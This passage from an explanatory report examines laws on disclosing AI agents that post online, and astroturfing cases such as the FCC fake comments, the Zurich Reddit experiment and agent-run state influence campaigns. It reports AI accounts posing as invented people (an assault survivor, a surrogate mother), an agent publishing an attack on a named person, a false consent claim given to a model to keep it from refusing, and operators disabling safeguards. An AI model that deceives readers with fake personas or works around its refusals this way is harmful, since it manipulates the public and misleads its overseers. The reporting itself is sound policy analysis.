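The Commission's guidelines also go further than Article 50(1). They require agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting", although the article mentions only the first. If courts accept this, an agent that argues with strangers on a forum will have to name its operator or sponsor as well as disclose that it is an AI. But courts may not accept it, because the Commission's examples in that passage are agents that make bookings, handle correspondence and negotiate contracts, where the other side plainly needs to know whom it is dealing with. It is harder to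 read the same duty into the article for forum comments.

One prominent notice before the first interaction usually suffices, but each new reader has a separate first interaction. An agent on a public forum therefore probably needs a notice on each post or a badge that always appears beside its account name. A notice buried in terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or a vague word like "assistant" is not enough. Providers can omit the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the Commission limits this to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt. A code-review chatbot available only to professional developers qualifies. MJ Rathbun, which had a human name and an account on a public site, probably wouldn't have qualified.

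It is less clear who provides an OpenClaw agent. Open-source AI systems must comply with Article 50, but makers of open-source components that aren't AI systems themselves are exempt, and OpenClaw without a model might be such a component. The model's developer isn't obviously the provider either, since Article 50 applies to systems and doesn't explicitly apply to models. The remaining candidate is the operator, who combines OpenClaw with a model and names the resulting agent. The guidelines treat a company that builds an interactive system for its own use as its provider, so a marketing firm that assembles its own agent is probably both provider and deployer. A hobbyist could be in the same position, although nobody has tested this.

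### Marking text for machines

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in machine-readable form and provide a way to detect the marks. The duty covers the posts an agent publishes but not its internal reasoning, web requests or source code. Correcting someone's grammar doesn't trigger it, but paraphrasing that changes the style and meaning does. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, gave systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 a transition period, which ended on December 2, 2026.

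The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, sets out a voluntary way to comply. Formats that can carry metadata need both a signed metadata record and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). The 14-word insomnia post falls below that threshold, as will many reviews and comments, and short posts are a large part of what persuasive agents write.

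About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July (European Commission, 2026), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models most agents use. But a forum reader who suspects a post is AI-generated may not be able to check it, because the code lets providers limit detection for plain text to verified expert users.

### Disclosing AI text on matters of public interest

Under Article 50(4), deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that an AI generated or manipulated it, in a form readers can see without a detector. Under the guidelines, informing the public includes giving it opinions, and matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. A post on an open forum counts as published, but a message to a small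 private group doesn't.

This duty generally does not cover advertising copy, but the Commission's example of exempt copy excludes claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. A post in which Dana, the invented hobbyist, says that a pair of headphones sounds wonderful would therefore need no label under Article 50(4), while the insomnia post probably would.

The rule for images is stricter. Deployers must label deep fakes, which the Commission says include realistic images of people who don't exist but plausibly could. One of its examples is a video of a synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product. If Dana has a lifelike AI-generated portrait, the marketing firm may have to label it even though it needn't label the text.

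Several of the parties behind a post have no deployer duties. A platform that only hosts the content isn't a deployer, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. A company that hires an advertising agency isn't one either if it lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI, so a sponsor can avoid the duty by leaving those decisions to the agency. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are also exempt, even if they post deep fakes on social media. This exemption probably covers MJ Rathbun's operator if the experiment brought in no regular income.

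The personal exemption also covers posts that people write themselves and then improve with AI. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or polish posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. In the researchers' mathematical model of a social network, these small shifts grow as people respond to one another's altered posts. A provider might have to watermark such a rewrite, but a private user can publish it without a label. A label would not help much, because readers would learn that an AI had worked on the post but not how it had shifted the opinion. The researchers conclude that existing EU law may be insufficient.

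Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two. Anyone who thinks an operator has broken the rules can complain to a national authority.

### What counts as human review?

Deployers can omit the public-interest label if a human has reviewed the text or an editor has controlled it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This suits newspapers, which already have editors and legal liability for what they print. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that the code's signatories commit to having suitable policies for both conditions.

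The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. At a minimum, the reviewer must check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review, quick approval without engaging with the content, and merely having an editorial policy don't count. The guidelines set no minimum time per post and no limit on how many posts one person may review.

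Suppose an advocacy group's agent publishes 300 posts a day about a proposed vaccination law. If reading and fact-checking each post takes four minutes, the group needs 20 hours of review a day, or two and a half full-time staff who know something about vaccines. Most of the obvious shortcuts don't qualify for the exemption. Reviewing a sample leaves the other posts unreviewed, and a check by a second AI is still automated review. If the group approves a message once and lets the agent adapt it to each discussion, any substantive change an AI makes after approval ends the exemption.

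The group could probably avoid the label by using a queue in which the agent writes drafts, a competent person checks each one and can reject it, and ordinary software publishes the approved text unchanged. But this would delay replies, and the agent would lose much of its advantage in an argument, so adding the label would usually be easier. OpenClaw's sample schedule could qualify during its first 30 days if the owner does more than glance at the drafts, but not once standing approval begins.

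Editorial responsibility is a further obstacle for operators who want to stay anonymous. According to the European Commission, the identity and contact details of the person or organisation that holds it should be public and easy to find. A publisher can therefore omit the AI-identity disclosure only if it makes something close to an operator disclosure. This seems a fair exchange for a newspaper, whose readers know where to complain. It helps readers less when an agent has an invented biography, because they would still believe, for example, that a nurse wrote the content.

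The exemption applies only to the public-interest label. The provider must still add a machine-readable mark to the text. An agent that converses with readers must still identify itself as AI, unless humans properly review its replies and send them as the participants in the conversation.

### Naming the political sponsor

Regulation (EU) 2024/900, on political advertising, has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Every political advertisement must be labelled as one, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The label must name the sponsor and, if different, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. It must also state which election, referendum or legislative process the advertisement concerns, and whether the advertiser used targeting techniques. A linked notice gives more detail, including the amounts spent and where the money came from. The maximum fine is 6% of annual income or turnover.

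Political advertising includes messages by or for parties and candidates, as well as messages designed and likely to influence a vote or legislation. It normally involves payment, but in-house work also counts, so a party can't avoid the rules by running its own agent. The regulation doesn't cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

For political persuasion, a sponsor's name is often more useful than an AI label. A voter who learns that a property developer paid for comments in favour of rezoning has a good reason to discount them, whether a person or an AI wrote them. But the regulation relies on the sponsor's information passing through advertising firms to the publisher. An agent that joins a discussion from an ordinary account doesn't buy advertising space, so the platform may not know that a sponsor exists.

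### China and New York

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. They cover text, images, audio and video, and place far more duties on platforms than American or EU labelling law does. AI services must add visible labels to certain types of content and hidden labels to file metadata, and users who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must then check for the hidden label. If they find one, they tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the user has declared the content, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If they only detect signs of AI themselves, they label it as suspected AI-generated content. These duties apply whether or not the content is meant to sell something, influence a vote or deceive anyone, so they would cover a hobbyist's agent. A service can supply output without a visible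 label to users who ask for it, if it makes their labelling duties clear and keeps records for at least six months.

New York's synthetic-performer law, which took effect in June 2026, is much narrower. Anyone who produces a commercial advertisement that they know contains a synthetic performer must conspicuously disclose this. A synthetic performer is a digital creation that appears to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The definition requires a visual or audiovisual performance, so the law would cover a video of Dana unboxing the headphones but not Dana's forum posts. The law exempts audio advertisements, and media companies aren't liable for advertisements they merely carry.

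### Does the FTC object to state disclosure laws?

In December 2025, a White House executive order directed the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception. The FTC released a proposed policy statement, "Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems", on July 1, 2026. It warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. As Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes it, the FTC reasons that consumers expect answers to be as accurate as possible because developers market their models as helpful, so a developer that steers a model towards some other goal without disclosing it is likely to deceive them.

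This reasoning doesn't seem to apply to laws that only require disclosure. An agent that adds "I am an AI" makes its post more accurate without having to change the rest. The proposal also treats clear and conspicuous disclosure as a way for developers to avoid liability, so it would be odd for the FTC to object when a state requires it. A law that dictated what a model must say about a disputed subject would be a more likely target. A policy statement only explains how an agency intends to use its powers, so it can't repeal California's or New York's law, although a company might cite it in court.

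The FTC's theory could even support more disclosure by agents. If secretly steering a model away from accuracy is deceptive, then hidden instructions to sell headphones seem clearly deceptive, and the remedy would be an intent disclosure. But the FTC's statement concerns developers and the consumers who use their products, and a forum member reading Dana's post isn't using an AI product.

A strongly critical Techdirt article argues that steering is simply editing, so regulating it raises free-speech problems. The article also argues that disclosure may not work as the FTC expects. Its example is Truthly, a Catholic chatbot that discloses its religious outlook but also promises to tell users the truth. Consumers might struggle to reconcile the two statements, and the FTC could then treat the disclosure as ineffective.

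### Three posts under each law

Suppose a professional operator's agent publishes three posts under a human persona. The first, paid for by a headphone maker, describes how the company's headphones made a miserable commute bearable. The second, published on behalf of a political party, reads "As a nurse, I'm voting no in the hospital referendum." The third advises parents on measles boosters and is unrelated to any sale, vote or pending legislation. All three are text only, no human reviews them, and the agent answers replies. The table assumes that each law applies where the readers are.

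| Law | Product story | Political comment | Public health post |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Must disclose that it is a bot | Must disclose that it is a bot | Not covered |
| AI Act, Article 50(1): interaction | Must disclose that it is an AI and, according to the guidelines, on whose behalf it acts | Same | Same |
| AI Act, Article 50(2): marking | Watermark, unless the text is very short | Same | Same |
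| AI Act, Article 50(4): public-interest text | Probably no label, because it makes no health, safety or sustainability claims | Visible AI label | Visible AI label |
| Regulation (EU) 2024/900 | Not covered | Label naming the party as sponsor | Not covered |
| China's labelling measures | AI label and user declaration | Same | Same |
| New York synthetic-performer law | Not covered, because it is text only | Not covered | Not covered |
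| FTC's proposed statement | Creates no labelling duty for the post | Same | Same |

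## Is compulsory disclosure compatible with free speech and anonymity?

Labelling laws make people publish statements they might prefer to leave out. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts such requirements much as it restricts censorship. A state can probably require a seller's agent to identify itself as an AI, but it would have trouble requiring the same of an agent that posts a private person's opinions. European courts ask whether a limit on expression is proportionate, a test that allows more labelling requirements.

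### The argument against compulsory disclosure

The argument starts from the right to speak anonymously. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio opposing a school tax, some of them unsigned. According to the Federal Election Commission, the state's elections commission fined her $100 because Ohio required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever issued it. The Supreme Court overturned the fine in 1995, calling anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority."

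According to the headnotes to the U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), Ohio's law was too broad because it applied to truthful leaflets as well as false ones, to people acting alone, to ballot issues, and to leaflets distributed months before a vote. A labelling law for all AI agents would be at least as broad. Justice Scalia (1995) dissented, pointing out that every state except California had some law like Ohio's.

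The next step in the argument is that a person who speaks through software is still speaking. Lamo and Calo (2019) make the strongest version of this argument in *Regulating Bot Speech*, though they had much simpler bots in mind. They note that the Supreme Court has extended the same free speech principles to new media such as the internet and video games. In their view, a bot's posts are protected even if its creator can't predict them, and readers have their own right to receive them. The Cato Institute's *New Bill Would Ban Internet Bots Speech* likened a proposed federal ban on campaign bots to banning megaphones at rallies.

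This step is less secure for agents. Lamo and Calo cite a scholar who would end protection once a machine acts so independently that nobody can be said to direct its message. MJ Rathbun's operator denied ordering the post attacking Scott Shambaugh or reading it beforehand. An operator who offers that defence can't easily also claim the post as their own protected speech, though its readers might still have rights.

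If the posts are the operator's speech, a mandatory label forces the operator to make an extra statement. Outside commerce, courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such a requirement, under which the government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Lamo and Calo doubt that a single law for all bots could meet this standard, because no single interest justifies it in every context. Some bots also depend on readers not knowing they are bots. Lamo and Calo describe an experiment in which Kevin Munger ran Twitter bots that posed as black or white men and rebuked people for using a racial slur. Use of the slur fell most after rebukes from apparently white men with many followers. A label would have ruined the experiment and probably weakened the rebukes.

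Labels may also do little about the harms that legislators cite. Openly labelled bots can still make a politician look popular by following him in large numbers, or ruin a discussion by flooding it with nonsense. A court is less likely to accept a burden on speech that achieves little.

Enforcing a disclosure law can expose anonymous speakers. Lamo and Calo imagine an account that keeps criticising a local politician. The politician suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor, who can investigate only by finding the person behind the account. Either the platform has to identify the bot's operator, or a human critic has to come forward to prove the account isn't a bot. In 2019 an accused human could usually prove they were human by holding a conversation, but agents can now do that too. A platform could certify that an account holder is human, or the holder could use a personhood credential,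 but the prosecutor wouldn't have to accept either.

Labels also make bot posts easy to filter, so a platform could block them all to save itself trouble, and a foreign government could do so to silence critics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* similarly warns that imprecise labelling laws could suppress the people they are meant to protect.

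Lamo and Calo still recommend some disclosure rules, each written for a particular type of bot and justified by a specific harm, and they suggest starting with commercial bots. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a blanket law, such as California's failed AB 410, than against a label on advertising.

### The case for disclosure

A label such as "An AI runs this account" discloses much less than Ohio required, because it reveals no name or address. McIntyre's case is therefore a better objection to how a state might enforce a label than to the label itself.

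The government also has far more freedom to regulate commercial speech. The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising, so a state that may ban testimonials from invented customers can surely take the lesser step of requiring disclosure. For other commercial speech, courts generally apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to directly advance a substantial interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

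*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, set an even more lenient test for mandatory factual disclosures. A state can require them if they are reasonably related to preventing consumer deception. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said this test applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial."

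*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited this leniency. California had required pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post notices. The Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. It also found that a notice about whether a centre had a medical licence was unduly burdensome because it could drown out the centre's own message.

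Mandatory product warnings can also violate the First Amendment. Morgan Lewis' *Court Holds Prop 65 TiO2 Warning Violates First Amendment* (2025) describes a ruling that California can't force cosmetics companies to print a cancer warning about titanium dioxide. Courts have disagreed about graphic images on cigarette packs, which one appeals court considered factual and another considered an order not to smoke. In *The Right Not to Speak*, Calvert (2026) makes a related objection that state warnings about the dangers of social media are subjective.

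The label "Posted by an AI" seems safe by comparison because it is short and the operator knows whether it is true. A label warning readers about manipulative machines would be much riskier for the state to require. Even the short label could mislead if a person supplied every argument and the AI only rewrote the sentences.

### Advertisements, elections and opinions

The paid headphone story proposes a purchase, so a state could very likely require both an AI label and a sponsorship disclosure.

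The referendum comment is a harder case. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for campaign advertisements because voters have an interest in knowing who is speaking to them about a candidate. That interest supports naming the party that paid for the comment, but it supports an AI label less directly, since knowing who paid for a comment is different from knowing what wrote it. If a resident's agent posted the same comment without payment, the case would look a lot like McIntyre's.

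The measles post is general opinion, so a compulsory label would probably face strict scrutiny. Public health is an important interest, but a court would ask why the state couldn't publish better information itself. Even a deliberate lie may be protected, because the recognised exceptions, such as fraud and defamation, typically require a specific harm or a material benefit to the speaker. The agent that invents vaccine stories without being paid is therefore one of the hardest to regulate.

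A disclosure law that covers only election posts regulates speech because of its topic, which itself brings strict scrutiny, while a law that covers every bot also applies to harmless art, research and jokes. *I Smell a Bot*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, suggests that California expand the commercial part of its bot law and avoid appearing to target politics. *Everything Is Not Terminator* is more optimistic and argues that specific revisions could make an early version of the California bill constitutional. The law that California passed in 2018 has apparently never been fully tested in court.

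### Recent rulings on election content and platforms

States have mostly lost court challenges to their newer laws. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, satirists challenged AB 2839, a California law against deceptive digital images, audio and video about elections. One of them had made a parody advertisement with an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice. The law let anyone who received such content sue, and exempted satire only if the maker labelled it as manipulated.

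The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. Judge John Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but found that California hadn't shown that narrower laws, fact-checking and replies from other speakers would fail. The law also punished content likely to harm a candidate while allowing content that flattered one. The label it required on satire would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." His injunction protects only the named plaintiffs.

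Much of this reasoning doesn't carry over to agents. AB 2839 depended on what a video showed, whereas a bot law depends on what is posting, and a label of a few words needn't crowd out a comment. But the judge also refused California's request to apply the gentler test that courts use for campaign-finance disclosures. He held that even a transparency law faces strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech, which would be a serious problem for an AI label on the referendum comment.

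Mendez took that rule partly from *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California's AB 587 required social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The trial judge had applied *Zauderer*, following two other appeals courts, according to the ruling on FindLaw. The Ninth Circuit reversed in September 2024. It held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they would make companies reveal their opinions on contested political subjects, and that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional.

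An AI label reveals no political opinion, so operators can't rely on the court's main reason, but they can rely on its broader statement about transparency laws when the post itself isn't commercial. That statement may not last. Goldman (2024) observes in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that the Supreme Court has increasingly signalled that it will treat all compelled corporate speech as commercial. Even then, a private person's agent might get stronger protection than a company's.

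Judge Mendez struck down California's AB 2655 for a different reason. The law would have required platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). *Almost Every First Generation State AI Law Has Failed* (2026), an article reposted by the plaintiff's lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, reports that Mendez relied on Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what others post. Section 230 limits what states can demand of platforms, but it probably gives operators no defence for what their own agents publish.

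A Montana case from September 2026 is closer to a labelling dispute. MediaPost reported that the state's law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content. A political committee had altered candidates' photographs on flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the judge found the law likely unconstitutional because it discriminated by content and viewpoint and wasn't narrow enough. The order is preliminary and protects only the committee and its treasurer. A bot law that covered praise as well as attacks would avoid the viewpoint problem, but it would still face strict scrutiny if it covered only election posts.

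### The European approach

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but adds that it "carries with it duties and responsibilities." Governments can limit expression by law for listed purposes, such as protecting health or other people's rights, if the limit is necessary in a democratic society. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires limits to be proportionate. Political speech gets strong protection, but a law that singles out political advertising isn't presumptively invalid, as it would be in America. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights even upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, by nine votes to eight.

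The same court also treats anonymity as an interest to be weighed against others. *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (no. 3)* (2021) concerned an order requiring a newspaper to identify people who had commented about politicians on its website. The court held that there is no absolute right to anonymity online. But it ruled against Austria because the Austrian courts had ordered the disclosure without balancing the commenters' interests against the politicians'.

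The EU's AI Act reflects this method. It exempts personal use and lets makers of obviously satirical deep fakes disclose them in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Such a rule might have satisfied the parodists in California. Courts have had little time to test the Act's labelling duties.

### A dissident with a recognisable style

Suppose a university lecturer criticises her government under an invented name. An analyst might identify her by comparing the punctuation, sentence lengths and favourite words in her posts with those in the hundreds of articles she has published. In 2013 this kind of analysis helped to confirm that J.K. Rowling had written a crime novel under a pseudonym. To avoid being identified, the lecturer gives her notes to an AI agent, which rewrites them in plain prose, posts them, and answers comments while she teaches.

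An AI label wouldn't name an anonymous writer who publishes through an agent, but it could still hurt her. Readers might assume that a machine had invented arguments that are entirely hers, and her government could filter out every labelled post. If she left the label off, an official could use the omission as a pretext to demand her identity from the platform. Using the agent is also risky, because her original notes may go to an outside model company that a court could order to hand them over.

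California's bot law wouldn't cover her, since she isn't selling anything or trying to influence an election. AB 410 probably would have. In the EU, she might qualify for the personal exemption. If she didn't, she could use the label and stay anonymous, but avoiding the label through human review would require making her name public. The European Commission's view that an agent should disclose on whose behalf it acts would be worse for her, because it could defeat the purpose of using one. A court that weighed her interests would have good reason to reject that view.

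An exemption for unpaid individuals who post opinions would protect her, but it would also attract covert campaigns. A government's fake dissident and a real one can look identical to a reader, because both have an invented name, AI-written prose and no visible sponsor. It would be safer to require evidence before anyone loses their anonymity. Many American courts already do this in defamation cases. They require the accuser to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the statements at issue and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the harm of unmasking against the harm to the accuser. A similar rule for agents would require an official to show signs of payment or coordination before learning who the lecturer is. Some covert campaigns would escape, because evidence of payment is often hard to get without knowing who the operator is.

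## What do astroturfing cases show about who is caught and who pays?

Astroturfing makes an organised, sponsored campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. Regulators, journalists and platforms have exposed many such campaigns, but the sponsor has often escaped any penalty. Typically the sponsor hires a firm, the firm invents the supporters, and investigators then have to prove that the sponsor knew. If the sponsor is a foreign government, regulators may be unable to fine anyone.

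### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, was preparing to repeal its net neutrality rules. These stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies extra for faster delivery. The FCC invited public comments and received more than 22 million. After an investigation, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press). One comment urging repeal used the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier, according to an extract from the attorney general's report in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*.

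About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry funded. The campaign ran through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members included AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast, and cost $4.2 million, according to Common Dreams (2021). That works out at about 50 cents per fake comment. The industry used lead generators, which are marketing firms that collect consumers' details for other companies. They were supposed to sign people up to the campaign by offering gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of them made up the responses instead, using the names and addresses of real people who hadn't agreed to anything.

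About 9.3 million fake comments also supported net neutrality. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that a single college student in California had apparently submitted 7.7 million of them. That was almost as many as an industry campaign produced with a budget of millions. The student automated the submissions, and HuffPost quotes the attorney general's finding that the names and addresses on the fake comments supporting net neutrality were "generated by software".

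The industry's contractors made their fraud easier to notice by using real names. People could find comments they had never written, and families could find comments in the names of dead relatives. The student invented the commenters, so there was no real person to complain about being impersonated. But no one could tell from suspicious comments alone who had ordered them. To establish that, the attorney general's office obtained tens of thousands of internal emails, planning documents, bank records and invoices, along with hundreds of millions of data records, according to the Benton Institute's *New York Office of the Attorney General*. Few journalists or academics could have obtained that material.

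Only contractors paid. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits. In May 2023, three more firms, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, agreed to pay $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). LCX's share was $400,000, according to Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate penalties. Neither round of settlements included the student.

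The broadband companies paid nothing because the attorney general found no evidence that they had direct knowledge of the fraud. Law&Crime quotes the report's conclusion that the office "has not found that these parties violated New York law", although their conduct "raises serious concerns". The companies had ordered real signatures and received fake ones, so they could present themselves as the contractors' victims.

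Techdirt (2023) called the second settlement a slap on the wrist and complained that the investigation had singled out the proxy firms. The first criticism is a little unfair, because the contractors together paid about $5 million, more than the industry had spent on the whole campaign. The second is stronger. The industry got millions of comments that, in the attorney general's words, provided "cover" for the repeal. Its members would have been in a worse legal position if they had checked the comments and found they were fake, which gives sponsors like them good reason not to check.

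### Devumi and Sunday Riley

In October 2019, the FTC announced settlements on the same day with a company that sold fake popularity to others and another that faked popularity for itself.

Devumi sold followers, views and likes to actors, athletes, musicians and others who wanted to seem influential. According to the FTC, it filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers alone. *The New York Times* exposed the business in January 2018 by tracing its accounts, some of which copied the names and photographs of real users, including a teenager in Minnesota. The FTC charged Devumi and its owner, German Calas, with giving customers the means to deceive the public. The settlement set a judgment of $2.5 million, but Calas had to pay only $250,000 because he couldn't afford the rest. The FTC didn't charge the customers, although they were the ones displaying the fake followers.

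Managers and staff at the cosmetics brand Sunday Riley, not a contractor, posed as ordinary customers and reviewed the brand's products on the website of the retailer Sephora for nearly two years. In a 2016 email, the founder asked employees to open three accounts each under different identities and explained how to hide where they were connecting from. She also asked them to mark negative reviews as unhelpful so that Sephora might remove them. Sephora took down some of the fake reviews, but the public learned of the scheme only when a self-described former employee of the brand posted the email on Reddit in 2018.

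The case against Sunday Riley was very clear, since the head of the company had given written orders. But the company paid nothing and didn't admit wrongdoing. It only had to promise not to do it again, and two of the FTC's five commissioners objected that this would deter nobody. The FTC generally couldn't fine a company for a first offence of this type, which was one reason for the later fake-review rule.

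### The University of Zurich experiment

The comments in the FCC's files mostly repeated prewritten texts. By late 2024 a language model could write a different argument for every reader, and a team at the University of Zurich tested this on people who didn't know they were taking part.

The researchers chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who changes their mind gives a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. The researchers used 34 accounts. Over roughly four months, the accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

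The experiment compared three kinds of comment. Generic comments responded only to the discussion, a second kind imitated the forum's style, and personalised comments drew on another model's guesses about the target's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history. The researchers reported success rates of 18% for personalised comments, 17% for generic ones and about 3% for human commenters. That would make the profiling almost worthless, since it added only one percentage point. The figures need caution because the team never published the study. Fewer than 8% of the comments overall received deltas, so the researchers must have calculated their rates on a smaller base. A delta also shows only that someone found an argument impressive at the time.

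The AI accounts often invented relevant experience. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and another, arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, claimed to have been a surrogate mother. Others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans. The researchers also falsely stated in the profiling model's instructions that the Reddit users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", probably to stop the model from refusing.

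The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, after data collection had ended. Reddit's spam filters had caught 21 of the 34 accounts, but its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, acknowledged in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the company didn't know an experiment was under way. Removing suspicious accounts one at a time evidently doesn't reveal that the same people run them. If the team had stopped posting without telling anyone, the other 13 accounts might still pass for ordinary users.

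#### Did human review mean that the accounts weren't bots?

The forum bans bots, and the researchers argued that their accounts weren't bots because a human had reviewed every comment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes their statement that they "manually reviewed each comment posted to ensure they were not harmful." The argument has some merit. At about 15 comments a day, the team had time to read them all, which is far more supervision than MJ Rathbun received. California's bot law covers accounts whose posts are not the result of a person, and a court might accept that a post is the result of the person who approves it.

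The argument doesn't help the researchers much, though, because the forum also banned undisclosed AI-generated comments. They admitted breaking that rule and apologised, saying that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. A moderator added that accounts claiming to be a black man or an assault survivor had broken Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation, which applies whether a person or software writes the comments.

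The review was also a poor safeguard. Reviewers checked for harm but not for truth, and any reviewer who read "I am a sexual assault survivor" knew that the claim was false. The European Commission's guidelines require at least a fact check, so a reviewer following them would have had to reject it. The check for harm also had gaps, since one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

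Human review arguably makes the Zurich researchers more responsible. Because they reviewed all 1,783 comments, they can't claim that they never saw a particular lie, as the operator of an unsupervised agent could.

#### What happened to the researchers

Lee called the project an "improper and highly unethical experiment". Reddit banned all the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the team. Before the study, the university's ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Afterwards the university gave the project's leader a formal warning but initially defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish.

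The team had read strangers' posting histories for personal details, yet the university cited privacy when it declined to name the researchers, and the moderators also withheld their names. The team lost a publication, which matters to academics, but there was no reported fine. This was a mild punishment for deceiving people, although the team had confessed and had nothing to sell.

### Campaigns run by agents in 2026

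The Zurich researchers created the accounts and approved the comments themselves, but in campaigns reported in September 2026, agents did nearly all of this work. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a *New York Times* article, described operations by groups in China, Iran and Israel. The groups built hundreds of agents on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to US officials and security researchers, the agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated the messages. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse such work.

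A longer version of the article, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), gives more detail on the Iranian campaign. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. They had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of the year, though it is unclear from the article whether many of those were also fake.

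The campaigns were crude, which seems to have helped expose them. US intelligence, technology companies and security experts noticed the activity, concluded that the Chinese and Iranian campaigns had state backing, and traced two Israeli ones to private companies. Much of this rests on officials who spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check the attribution. A report by Meta in August also identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI, but it gave few details.

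These campaigns may not be typical. Two Six Technologies, a US contractor that tracks foreign propaganda, found that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts roughly halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The number active on X stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the company concluded that these actors were not widely using agents to create accounts. They were probably using AI to write better posts instead. This finding is consistent with the campaigns described above if agent-run campaigns are new and still rare. The contractor can also count only the accounts it recognises as inauthentic, so it would miss those run by a convincing agent.

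#### IntelEye's defence

One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of NSO Group, the spyware maker that the US has blacklisted. IntelEye's agents replied to posts about Israel's coming national election and published content for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

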